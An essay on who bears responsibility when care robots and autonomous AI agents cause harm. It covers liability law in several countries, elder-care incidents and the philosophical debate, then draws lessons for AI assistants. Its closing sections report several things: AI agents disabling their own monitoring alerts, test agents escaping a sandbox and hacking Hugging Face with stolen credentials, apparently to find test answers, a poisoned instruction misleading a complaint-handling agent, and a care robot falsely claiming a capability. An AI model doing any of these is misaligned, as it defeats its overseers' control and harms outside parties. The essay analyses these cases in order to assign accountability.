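Japan's Product Liability Act of 1994 also makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects, without proof of negligence. It covers movable things, so it applies to faulty software built into a robot but probably not to software sold separately. Liability depends on the product's condition when the manufacturer delivered it, so the Act is poorly suited to defects introduced by later updates. It has no equivalent of the new European presumptions. A Japanese resident might do better to sue for breach of the care contract or for negligence, for which employers are also liable under the Civil Code.

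In the United States, liability depends mainly on state law. Most states hold makers strictly liable when a product departs from its own design. Claims that the design or warnings were inadequate often depend on whether the maker acted reasonably, so they resemble negligence claims. Since January 2026, California's Civil Code has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

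This rule would stop both the maker and the care home from blaming the robot, but it doesn't make either of them liable. A defendant in California can still argue that its conduct did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen the injury, or that someone else was more at fault. The argument about foreseeability matters most for a responsibility gap.

In October 2026, China's *People's Daily* published an article on injuries caused by robots, *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (roughly, "A child running in a restaurant is knocked down by a delivery robot: who is liable?"). In it, the law professor Zheng Fei explains that a robot cannot itself be liable. Under the Civil Code, victims can claim against the producer or seller of a defective product, and against the operator of a public venue who failed to keep people safe. In September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued opinions confirming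 that product liability applies to defective AI products. Under these opinions, courts may also collect evidence that a party cannot obtain for objective reasons.

Zheng says victims struggle to prove their case because companies hold the operating logs, and suggests that courts could explore adjusting the burden of proof. Another law professor, Zhang Li, proposes admission rules, safety assessments and accident reports for humanoid robots in public places, including elder-care institutions. The European presumptions address Zheng's problem more directly than a power to collect evidence, because they also specify what the court should conclude when a company withholds evidence.

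Chinese workers also have some protection. An employer is liable for harm that staff cause in their work and can recover the compensation it pays only from an employee who acted intentionally or with gross negligence. A nursing assistant who missed a silent alarm should rarely have to reimburse the home for compensating a family, though this doesn't prevent her manager from fining her under the home's own rules.

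### No judgment on a care robot

No court in these countries appears to have published a judgment on a care robot injuring an older person, and no settlement of such a claim appears to be public. People may still have been injured or compensated, because insurers settle claims privately and a family may blame a fall on frailty without asking for the sensor's log. The EU directive will make some future cases easier to find, since member states must publish final product liability judgments from their appeal courts. That duty doesn't cover settlements or most lower-court judgments.

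The decided case in the *People's Daily* article that is closest to a care robot case involves a delivery robot. In March 2024, the robot knocked over a three-year-old who was running in a restaurant in Chaozhou, southern China, and cut the child's brow. The restaurant paid part of the medical costs and waived the bill, but the family sued for more than 10,000 yuan. The restaurant said staff had repeatedly asked the mother to watch her child. The court found that the restaurant had not proved it kept its customers safe, and that the guardian had also been careless. It ordered the restaurant to bear 50% of the loss.

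The court reached that result by asking what the restaurant and the guardian should have done, without needing a theory of machine autonomy. A court could ask the same about a care home whose robot runs into a resident in a corridor. The comparison has limits, since a resident with dementia has no guardian beside her and the home has taken on the duty to look after her.

Other Chinese cases ended without a judgment. *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (September 2026), also from Yicai, reports that a robot at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the lip during a demonstration. The dispute was settled after more than nine months, on terms the museum would not disclose. The lawyer Luo Sikai told Yicai that the museum, the company running the demonstration and the operator's employer could all have duties, but that the maker need not pay without evidence of a defect. Luo pointed out that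 police issue a finding on each party's responsibility after a road accident, but no trusted third party does this for robots. Insurers also have almost no past claims on which to base their prices.

### Compensation without blame

In March 2026, a performing robot in a Linyi shopping centre struck a boy who had climbed over a safety cordon. Staff had warned people to keep away, but the robot could not stop its martial-arts routine in time. *Legal Daily*'s *机器人租赁纠纷频发，责任如何认定* (July 2026) reports that the rental company paid all the boy's medical costs. At a Shenzhen trade fair in 2016, a worker pressed the wrong button and drove a robot into a glass panel, and the broken glass cut a visitor's ankle. The *People's Daily* reports that the maker compensated the visitor while insisting that the robot's quality was unrelated to the accident.

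A company may pay because it is at fault, because it wants to protect its reputation, or because a trial would cost more than paying for the injury, so a payment alone doesn't show that the company was at fault. Under the EU's product liability rules, even a judgment against the company may not show this, because the court doesn't have to find that anyone was careless. EU legislators justify this as a fair way to share the risks of modern technology. A maker can insure itself and spread the cost over every robot it sells, while a man with a broken hip bears the whole loss if nobody pays him.

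In the invented accident, the resident could therefore receive full compensation from the maker before anyone has established who was to blame. The programmer may have ignored a failed test, a director may have released the update early against advice, or the engineers may have done everything reasonably expected of them. The manager might deserve criticism for leaving the e-mail unread, even if a test weight would not have exposed the fault.

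A maker can also be to blame without being liable. If it knowingly sells a dangerous monitor and a carer happens to check on the resident in time to prevent injury, the maker deserves blame but owes the resident no damages for injury. A maker can also avoid liability because the victim sues too late, though its conduct is no less blameworthy. A victim generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the liable company, and loses the right to sue ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. An ordinary update doesn't restart the ten years.

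Quick payment spares an injured resident years of argument, but it can also end the inquiry into what went wrong. Once paid, the resident has little reason to demand the robot's log, and the maker may prefer a confidential settlement to explaining the failure. The home could still ask for an explanation, since it has other residents to lift. It should stop using the robot until the maker has explained why the robot let go.

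## Do the cases show a responsibility gap?

Whether care robots create responsibility gaps depends on what people knew and what they could have done. A lawsuit would not settle this, because a court can order a robot's maker to pay without asking whether anyone was to blame. The table compares what people knew and could have done in six cases from Japan, Spain, the Nordic countries and Germany. It also compares who responded, who paid and who learned from each case.

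### Six cases compared

| Case | Could start and stop it | Knew how it fails | Had to respond | Took the blame | Paid for harm | Learned from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor in Japan: staff noticed too late and a resident broke a bone | Care staff, not yet used to the buttons | Unknown | Care staff | Unknown | Unknown | The facility; unknown for the maker |
| Temi in Barcelona: followed someone and ignored commands | One caregiver, whom a colleague had to call | The caregiver knew of glitches; cause of this one unknown | The same caregiver | Unknown | No injury reported | Unknown |
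| Paro at Sakura: a woman would not eat or sleep without it | Care staff | Care staff, once they saw her reaction | Care staff | Unknown | Unknown | Care staff, who limited its use |
| Evondos dispensers, 2019: software did not pass alarms on | Administrators set up the alarm chain; Evondos controlled the software | Evondos, by August 2019 | Carers, some of whom would have received no alarm | Unknown | No injury reported | Evondos |
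| Dispensers in Stjørdal: staff missed review dates | The municipality decided who used one | The municipality had set the dates itself | Home-care staff | The municipality | Unknown | The municipality |
| MORPHIA in Germany: any stoppages during home trials | Relatives and carers could steer it; otherwise unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The columns on blame and payment are almost empty. As far as is known, only the municipality of Stjørdal had to answer to anyone, after the county governor's audit. But a manager in Japan may have reprimanded a carer, or an insurer may have paid for the broken bone, without any public record.

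The table leaves out the nursing assistants in Chengdu because they described blame they expected, not an accident that had happened. It also leaves out the companies in China that compensated people they had injured, because those injuries happened outside elder care.

### Was nobody fairly responsible?

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, argues that a responsibility gap exists only when it would be unjust to blame anyone for what an autonomous system did, and the system's autonomy is the reason. A carer who can't answer an alarm because she is holding someone upright may be blameless, but because of the rota rather than the monitor's autonomy.

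The Temi case comes closest to meeting both conditions, because the robot was moving by itself and the cause remains unknown. If the person it followed had tripped, its engineers might have argued that no reasonable test would have revealed the problem. But the caregiver had deliberately left it running around colleagues who apparently could not stop it.

Königs thinks responsibility gaps cannot plausibly arise where carelessness or malice led to the harm. In his example, an engineer sends out a self-driving vehicle whose behaviour she can't predict, and makes no effort to identify or reduce the risks. She is responsible for the injuries it causes because she should have done more to protect people. The same reasoning applies to anyone who puts a mobile robot among frail people without showing the staff how to stop it.

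The Evondos fault is the clearest evidence against a responsibility gap. The software did not learn, and leaving an e-mail address blank is one of the simplest tests a developer could run.

Johannes Himmelreich denies that these gaps arise. According to Königs, he defines a gap as existing only if a human who had done the same thing as the machine would have been responsible. Königs objects that this depends on details the comparison leaves open. A human watcher who failed to report that a resident was getting up would be responsible if she was playing cards, but not if she had fainted. In Himmelreich's defence, the comparison captures what a family may feel it has lost when a monitor replaces a watcher, though the family can still ask the manager why the home made that change.

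Königs challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to name conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but blameless with an autonomous one. *Mele's Digital Zygote* (Søgaard and Stamatiou, 2025) offers a basis for an answer. Negligence depends on what a developer could have foreseen, and the paper argues that nobody can sort a neural network's outputs into foreseeable and unforeseeable ones. Training starts from random numbers, adjusts them after each random batch of data, and ends at one of possibly billions of imperfect solutions. The data the network then receives keep changing. If so, developers are responsible for either all of its harmful outputs or none of them.

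Yet Søgaard and Stamatiou also deny that the technology creates a gap, because they think people are just as unable to sort the consequences of their own actions. That is hard to accept, since it would also undermine ordinary judgments of negligence. A manager who can't tell which night a sensor will fail can still be negligent for not arranging another check.

Tigard (2021) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that no such gap exists. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument as follows. If responsibility can be traced to people, they can be held responsible for what the machine did. If it can't, nobody is a fitting target for blame, so it is a mistake to demand a culprit, and there is still no gap.

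The second half of this argument may only describe the gap in other words. A resident with a broken hip was still harmed by a device that others chose and profited from, and she may reasonably feel that someone owes her more than sympathy. Tigard could reply that accidents that are no one's fault also happen without machines, and that wanting to blame someone doesn't mean anyone is to blame. But this reply is convincing only after a proper search for someone at fault.

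Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, agree with Tigard that people routinely lack full knowledge and control and that we hold them responsible anyway. But they think he doesn't explain what justifies this. They justify it by arguing that holding people responsible helps them become more responsible. This would justify pressing a maker to test its software better, but not fining the trainee in Chengdu for breaking a rule she had never heard of, since telling her the rule would have taught her as much.

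Other philosophers accept that gaps exist. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* argues that appeals to the clinical standard of care wrongly assume that meeting it is morally sufficient. This is a good point, because a carer in Växjö could follow the alarm procedure exactly while a patient waited for hours. But then the people who wrote the procedure bear some responsibility. The paper also points out that committees and review boards share many high-risk medical decisions, which makes causes hard to trace. This is the problem of many hands, which Königs sets aside because it also arises without autonomous machines.

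Danaher even welcomes some gaps. Some choices are tragic because every option sacrifices something important, and letting a machine choose can relieve a person of that burden. If two alarms sound at once and only one carer is on duty, a system that sent her to one room would spare her the decision to leave the other resident waiting. But it might also protect the manager who could have prevented the choice by hiring a second carer.

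### If there is a gap, does it matter?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people with a ready excuse will take less care. Königs replies that careless people don't have that excuse, so the threat of blame, compensation or punishment can still deter them. He also questions whether it is always unjust to make a blameless person pay for damage. Some critics, writing about autonomous weapons, say it is disrespectful to let people be harmed when nobody can be held responsible. Königs thinks there are other ways to show respect, above all by preventing the harm. A care home could show respect by investigating a fall honestly and fixing the problems it finds.

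Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, answers that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes as little sense as a calamity that bothers nobody. Königs had partly anticipated this objection, saying that if a gap is problematic by definition, his claim becomes that there are no gaps. They therefore disagree partly about what “gap” means.

A more practical objection is that his deterrents work only if someone can show who was careless. In the table, both the cause of Temi's behaviour and what the maker of the Japanese monitor knew are unknown. A careless company could escape blame because nobody saved the log. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes replacing the single concept with "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Separating knowledge from control seems useful here, because a better log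 would help establish what happened but would not give a carer a stop button.

### The careful programmer and the unlucky nurse

A case shows a responsibility gap only if everyone took due care and the robot's autonomy still caused the harm. Mario Kropf, an ethicist at the University of Graz, offers three candidates in *Rethinking Backward-Looking Moral Responsibility as Care Robots Move Toward Superintelligence* (2026): the careful programmer, the unlucky nurse and the robot mistake. He argues that current robots lack the control, knowledge and intention needed for moral responsibility, but that holding the humans responsible in such cases burdens them.

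The careful programmer has done her work properly, so it would be unfair to blame her. But it would also be unfair to blame a careful engineer if an ordinary hoist broke because of an undetectable flaw in the steel. The programmer's case differs only if the robot learned or chose something that reasonable testing could not have revealed. Kropf could say that this is the danger with learning machines. Such a case is possible and would meet both of Königs's conditions, but none of the six cases in the table is known to be one.

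Kimani (2026), in *Cared for But Not Cared About?*, retells the case of the unlucky nurse, in which a concern is recorded only in a handwritten note, nobody updates the robot's record, and the patient gets a fatal dose. Kimani criticises shifting the duty onto the nurse. More generally, she argues that nurses have to supply the judgment and continuity that AI systems lack, but have little authority over how these systems are designed, bought or used.

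Keeping two records that can contradict each other is an old hazard in health care, and Nordic nurses already check medicine rolls for a similar reason. Whoever let the robot give drugs without such a check is more to blame than the nurse. In Kropf's defence, even a good check sometimes misses an error, and then everyone involved may be blameless. But that was already true of paper charts, so the robot's autonomy explains little of the responsibility gap.

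Kropf goes further with super-intelligent care robots, which he thinks could fill responsibility gaps by being morally responsible themselves, and could also help prevent bad outcomes. He argues that holding them responsible is possible and could even be necessary. A company could then use its robot's responsibility to excuse its own poor testing, but several parties can be responsible for the same injury, so blaming the robot need not reduce the blame its maker deserves.

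### Can a robot answer for what it did?

Kropf (2026) argues in *Should Care Robots Answer?* that care robots can already be answerable, though not accountable. An actor is answerable if others are justified in demanding an explanation from it, either because its action affected their interests or for another good reason, such as maintaining trust in a care home. The explanation must give the actor's reasons, which differ from the causes of the outcome. Whether blame should follow depends on whether the explanation is sincere and appeals to standards that others could accept.

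Answerability in this sense doesn't require intention. In Kropf's hypothetical example, the robot Pepper bumps into a nurse, Ben, who bumps into a patient, Eva, and makes her spill hot coffee on herself. Eva can reasonably ask Ben for an explanation, and he can clear himself by saying the robot pushed him. She would then want to ask someone why Pepper was moving around there.

In another example, a resident called Carry tells a group stories that Tom told her in confidence. The next day, the robot NAO does much the same. Kropf argues that Tom can demand an explanation from NAO too, because it harmed his interests in the same way. Its programmed priorities and learned patterns guide its actions, so they function somewhat like reasons. NAO could say that it didn't mean to make Tom angry. But it can't feel remorse or meaningfully accept punishment, so it isn't accountable. It is sincere only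 in the minimal sense that its statements reliably reflect the processes behind its actions.

Care robots can lack even that minimal sincerity. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide (2024) studied robots running commercial care software based on a large language model, which generates text from patterns learned in training. One robot falsely claimed that it could remind people to take their medicine. If Tom asked such a robot why it had repeated his stories, he would have little reason to believe its answer.

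*Social Assistive Robots in Healthcare* (2026) objects more fundamentally that robots carry out programmed functions and cannot answer for their actions, so responsibility remains with caregivers, designers and institutions. Kropf replies that questioning only the designers would neglect what the robot contributed. But Tom presumably also wants an assurance that it won't happen again, which only the people who control the robot's access to his secrets can give.

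A robot's apology could distract people from the humans responsible for a failure. Kureha (2023), in *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies*, sets out an initial argument that such apologies may lead people to assign responsibility wrongly. Researchers also disagree about whether people should blame robots. According to the University of Graz, Kropf, Spöck and Werner argue in *Blame the Robot* (2026) that care robots are suitable targets for "thin blame" without being moral agents. *Robots to Blame?* argues instead that blaming robots is irrational and in itself morally wrong. Swearing at a stuck robot seems harmless, as long as someone then finds out why it got stuck.

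It is still reasonable to want an answer. Tigard (2021), in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, describes how someone who has been wronged can ask the person responsible for an explanation and receive an excuse, a justification or an admission. Without an adequate answer, people cannot tell why they were affected.

A data recorder could help after an accident without the robot having to apologise. TUM's *Robotics in nursing care* describes a recorder for the care robot GARMI that stores all interactions so researchers can understand what happened. In Kropf's terms, the recording shows causes rather than reasons. A manager could use it to tell the family what the robot did, and would then have to explain why the home had allowed it.

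### Did the burden fall on people with little control?

The cases better support the view that responsible people existed but those with less control carried the burden. The Japanese monitors are the best example, because most of the casebook's remedies for missed alarms fell to carers rather than to makers or managers. Temi's caregiver in Barcelona was in a similar position.

This evidence is about carers' extra work and doesn't show that they also took the blame. In the Evondos case, the company did the repairs itself, which counts against even the claim about extra work. In Stjørdal, the county governor held the municipality to account.

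*Who is responsible?* (2025) raises the concern that robot errors may lead people to blame groups that are already disadvantaged. Poorly paid care workers would be an obvious group to study, but the cases in the table don't show whether their pay or social position affected how anyone judged them.

*Care ethics and the transformation of care* (2026) applies Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone to care robots, arguing that responsibility spread across designers, clinicians, institutions and algorithms becomes nobody's specific concern. This mixes two problems, because in a crumple zone one person takes too much of the blame, whereas when responsibility is nobody's specific concern, possibly no one is blamed. The Swedish lists of duties show that shared duties can still be specific. Kimani's account is better because it recognizes that many people and systems can contribute to an outcome, but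 still requires responsibility to be differentiated and accountability assigned.

### Were these ordinary failures?

Poor staffing, training and maintenance explain most of the known failures at least as well as autonomy does. Stjørdal's missed reviews are the clearest case, and the Japanese monitors that someone forgot to switch on are similar.

Kropp and Renner (2026) support this view by arguing that robots act only together with the people who deploy and maintain them. That was plainly true of Temi, but Temi is also the main evidence against calling every failure ordinary, because its own movements created the danger. The false claim about medicine reminders is further evidence, because the software composed it. But the maker could have discovered the error by asking the robot what it could do, so even this failure doesn't amount to a responsibility gap.

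A device can contribute to the harm even in a case described as "ordinary". If a care home cancels its rounds because it has a bed monitor and the alarm then fails, people's reliance on the device contributes to the harm, though the device's autonomy has little to do with it.

This view is also compatible with the one about unequal burdens, and both probably apply in the Japanese cases. Understaffing can explain why nobody reached a resident in time, and the carer on duty can still bear the consequences of her manager's decision.

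### Why a gap could have been missed

The evidence would be unlikely to reveal a responsibility gap even if one existed. Matthias's argument concerns machines that learn, but most of these devices decide little for themselves. Finding no gap with them is therefore weak evidence that there is none with robots that choose their own actions.

The trials were also short. Temi's lasted seven weeks, and people used MORPHIA for a total of 41 weeks. Even if no serious accident had happened in those 41 weeks, the true rate could be as high as one every 14 weeks, by the usual statistical standard and assuming accidents occur at random. A rare failure that no test had revealed might take years to appear.

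Researchers and technicians on site made the trials less like ordinary use. Their help in Barcelona and Helsinki may have prevented accidents and reduced the burden on staff. But researchers also recorded problems that might never have been formally reported, including the morning when Temi followed someone around.

Barcelona chose healthier residents, which probably also made injuries less likely. Someone who can step aside and call a carer is safer around a faulty robot than someone with dementia who uses a walking frame.

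Unreported failures could hide both a responsibility gap and unfair blame. The Japanese casebooks tend to include accidents that people can prevent, and a carer who expects a reprimand may not report a missed alarm. The totals in the accident register also don't show how managers treated the staff involved.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues want evaluations to include false alarms per day, staff workload and long-term reliability. These figures would show more of the burden on carers, but not who took the blame or who paid. Trials should also record who could have stopped the robot, what the maker and staff already knew, and whether anyone was disciplined or compensated.

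## What carries over to autonomous AI assistants

An autonomous AI assistant, often called an AI agent, is software that carries out multi-step tasks for a user with little supervision. If a shopkeeper asks one to handle a month's invoices, it might search her email for them, check each one against an order and pay it from her account.

Matthias's argument about responsibility gaps applies better to AI assistants than to a medication dispenser, because the assistants run on neural networks. The care cases therefore can't show whether assistants create such gaps. They are more useful as evidence of how people divide the work of supervising a machine.

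### What they share with care robots

Someone usually has to step in when an assistant gets stuck or needs approval, as one caregiver did for the robot Temi in Barcelona. An alarm helps only if that person is free to read it. The assistant's maker also tends to know more than its customers about how the software fails, as Evondos did with its dispensers.

Work that looks automatic still needs supervision. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before accepting. By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and AI had written about 90% of them. On a cautious estimate, developers'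 own use of AI raised their output by a factor of about 1.5. AI may or may not have caused the rest of the increase.

The total number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew only by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 code reviewers, and 77.8% also reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Like Temi's caregiver, these reviewers do work that a count of finished tasks does not include.

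### Where the comparison weakens

| Difference | Example | Lesson it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A dispenser in Växjö gives a carer half an hour before the time for a dose runs out. An assistant that acts once a second could take 1,800 steps in that time | A person on call can step in before any harm is done |
| Number of copies | The home near Barcelona had one Temi, but thousands of people can run the same assistant at once | A failure affects one home at a time |
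| Breadth of tasks | A dispenser only releases pills. An assistant may write code in the morning and pay bills after lunch | Staff can learn a short list of likely failures |
| Use of accounts | An assistant can send e-mails and payments in its user's name | Everyone can see that a machine was involved |
| Harm to outsiders | A care robot mostly endangers people the home already looks after. An assistant can damage a stranger's business | The injured person knows whom to ask for an explanation |

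When an assistant acts through its user's accounts, the user is more likely to become a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure she had little control over. If a shopkeeper's assistant cancels the wrong order, the supplier sees a message from the shopkeeper and will naturally blame her. She may not know that the assistant sent it.

Many of an assistant's actions can wait, so speed matters less than it seems. Unlike a fall, a large payment can be delayed, and a developer can build in an hour's wait before the money leaves the account.

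Alarms may be less dependable with AI assistants, however. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that AI agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Carers in Japan sometimes forgot to restart a bed monitor, but none described a monitor that had turned off its own alarm. If an assistant can turn off its own alarm, a lack of alerts is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, so the monitoring has to run on a separate system that the assistant can't reach.

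### Name a person for every alarm and give them time to respond

Växjö's written duties for dispensers specify which carer must answer each alarm, but they don't ensure that she has time to do so. A rule for AI assistants should therefore require that a named person answer the assistant's alerts and have enough time to do it.

Evidence from software companies suggests that time is already short. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that human reviewers commented on fell from 39% to 21%. About half of pull requests still got a human approval without a comment.

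*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a milder version of this in 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests written without AI, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those written with it. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted code and to 46% for other code, so reviewers seem to be reading everything less closely.

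With lighter review, the share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) fell slightly at He's company. A manager might cite this to argue that lighter review did no harm, and it is fairly good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But reverts only count faults that somebody noticed and chose to undo, and He and colleagues warn that they miss other defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The number of reverts per developer also rose about 1.4 times, which matters more than the share to the people who have to clean up.

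Utah is testing how much doctors can reduce their oversight of an AI's decisions. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI issues initial prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Doctors approve each of the first 100 prescriptions, review the next 400 after they are issued, and then check only a sample (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

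The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes somewhat stricter stages for pilots of this kind. At first, two physicians approve every prescription. The company can move on only if the AI and the physicians agree at least 95% of the time and the AI has never missed a condition that should have stopped it. In the last stage, physicians audit at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

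If doctors find no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, by the usual statistical standard. After 500 prescriptions without a serious error, it could still be as high as 0.6%. A rate of 0.6% may be acceptable for acne cream but would be alarming for insulin.

Every prescription also carries the name of a licensed physician, but in the last stage, up to 90% of prescriptions may go out without a doctor looking at them. A patient who has a bad reaction can easily find the named physician, who may then take the blame for a decision made without them. Blaming the physician would be fair only if they had a real say in the rules the AI follows and could suspend the AI.

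Doctors had already objected to an earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI made by Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians were to check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the board thought itself best placed to judge whether a renewal meets the standard of care. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state refused to suspend the pilot, finding that the system was operating safely.

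The state has nevertheless tightened its terms. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total before its AI could work with less review, but now needs 250 in each group of medicines. This is sensible because 250 correct renewals of a blood-pressure drug are little evidence of how the AI handles antidepressants. Checking each kind of task separately would take a long time for an assistant that does hundreds of them, and companies would be tempted to skip it.

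Utah is extending the programme with three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, reports Vaidya (2026) in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, warns in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that approving one use quickly leads to a much larger role for AI than anyone first envisioned.

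The biggest problem with naming a person for every alarm is the cost to small deployers. A shopkeeper who works alone can't keep somebody on call at night. Her assistant should stop when nobody answers, as Utah requires its clinical systems to stop and hand over any case beyond their limits. Stopping is usually safer for software than for a robot holding a man in the air, although a payroll run that stops on a Friday evening could leave staff unpaid all weekend.

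### Let responsibility follow the power to change or stop the system

The carers could not fix the fault that kept alarms from reaching them, but Evondos could. It seems fair that whoever can change or stop a system should have most of the responsibility for it.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental AI models. About 700 agents running on these models escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw to get into the platform's servers, and gained access to five customer datasets. Hugging Face believes that they were looking for the answers to the test.

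California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet decided between these accounts.

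Under this rule, responsibility clearly falls on OpenAI because it built the models, ran the test and decided which protections to leave out. Perhaps none of its engineers could have predicted this attack. But if the company knew that its models behaved unpredictably and still tested them carelessly, it resembles the engineer in Königs's example who sends out a vehicle whose behavior she can't predict. That would leave no responsibility gap, even though the agents found a way in that nobody had shown them. The spokesperson's reply may even help the state, because OpenAI could have prepared for a danger that every lab has identified.

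If OpenAI took every reasonable precaution, the break-in would be closer to a responsibility gap than any of the care cases. Either way, it is weak evidence of how often ordinary assistants cause harm, because the models involved were experimental and lacked the protections of a public release.

A user may also have the power to stop an assistant but be unable to use it in practice. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes commercial tools in which a single instruction launches a team of sub-agents that act without asking the user to confirm each step. It argues that if the developer's design keeps the user from seeing what the sub-agents do, the user's failure to step in does not relieve the developer of liability. That seems right, since a stop button is of little use to someone who doesn't know anything is wrong. OpenAI was in a similar position, because it says it learned of the attack only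 when Hugging Face told it days later. But unlike an ordinary user, OpenAI could have set up better monitoring.

A careless maker might also give up its power on purpose, for example by publishing a model for anyone to download and run. It could no longer change or stop those copies. The rule should therefore consider the power the maker had before release, when it could still have tested the model or withheld it.

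### Should the developer, deployer or user pay?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that handles complaints for an organisation. The agent follows a poisoned instruction (a command someone has planted to mislead it), refunds the wrong person and closes a file that should have stayed open.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, which deals mainly with Indian law, compares the deployer to an employer, which is liable for its staff because it controls how they work. The organisation in the example can probably configure, restrict and switch off the agent, so it would have to compensate the person whose file was closed. This helps her, because she can easily find the organisation but may never learn who made the software. But if the agent falls for a trick, a small organisation can't retrain the AI model the way an employer can retrain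 a clerk.

Others would make the developer pay. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) summarises two legal routes: product liability for a defective design, and unjust enrichment, under which a court takes away profits that a company made unfairly at other people's expense. Supporters expect both to push developers to make safer products. The developer is also the only party that can make every copy of the agent better at resisting planted commands.

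However, product liability leaves out much of the harm that assistants are likely to cause. For example, the organisation could not recover the refund under the European Union's revised directive. A developer also can't control everything people ask its agent to do. *Operational Agency* accepts that a user's malicious instruction can shift liability to the user, though a developer that made its tool easy to exploit may still owe part of the damages.

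*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests a law modelled on the Animals Act 1971, a British law on harm done by animals. The user would be the agent's "keeper" and would be strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) if she knew that the agent was dangerous and lost control of it. This would encourage people to think before deploying an agent. But unlike a tiger's owner, a user may have no way of knowing that her agent is dangerous. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* acknowledges, she would not be liable for an agent that had never misbehaved before, and its first victim would get nothing from her.

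The legal scholar Lior would hold an agent's principals strictly liable, identifying them by their involvement, supervisory power and direct control. According to the survey *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), she accepts that an agent can have several principals, including its developer and deployer, who can be jointly liable. An outsider would then not have to work out which of them made the mistake. But a careful company may have to pay for a careless partner's mistake, at least until it recovers the partner's share.

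The survey also covers a proposal to design agents that obey the law and refuse illegal orders, even from their principals. Such agents might prevent some harm, but someone would still have to pay for the damage when the agents failed.

*Acting with AI* (2026) would base liability mainly on fault. If the AI works as a limited tool and a defect causes the harm, ordinary product law would apply. If the AI carries out a longer plan, the court would examine who controlled the planning. This is fairer to careful companies than liability without fault, but an outsider rarely has the records to prove who controlled what. *Acting with AI* answers that missing evidence can count against the developer or deployer if they controlled the logging.

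Joint liability for the developer and the deployer is the best rule when an agent harms outsiders, because they never chose to deal with the agent and can't inspect it. The two companies could then divide the damages according to what each controlled, with missing logs counting against whoever should have kept them. A user should pay only if she gave a harmful instruction or ignored a clear warning. Small deployers might still find this too risky, since they could be liable for harm caused by a model they can't repair.

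### Require people to report failures to the maker

Makers of care robots in Japan seldom heard from care facilities about failures. Reporting failures would be even more valuable for AI assistants, because a developer can fix a fault in every copy it controls. A rare failure that might take years to appear in one care robot could also appear within a day in an assistant with 10,000 users.

Outsiders also need a way to report failures. Hugging Face managed to alert OpenAI, but a small business that receives hundreds of strange orders may not know whose assistant sent them. Developers could have each assistant identify itself and give an address for complaints, though an agent that has escaped its controls might not do so.

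A careless maker can ignore the reports or keep them to itself. California says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also alleges the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and cooperated constructively. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but nobody outside the company and the investigation can check.

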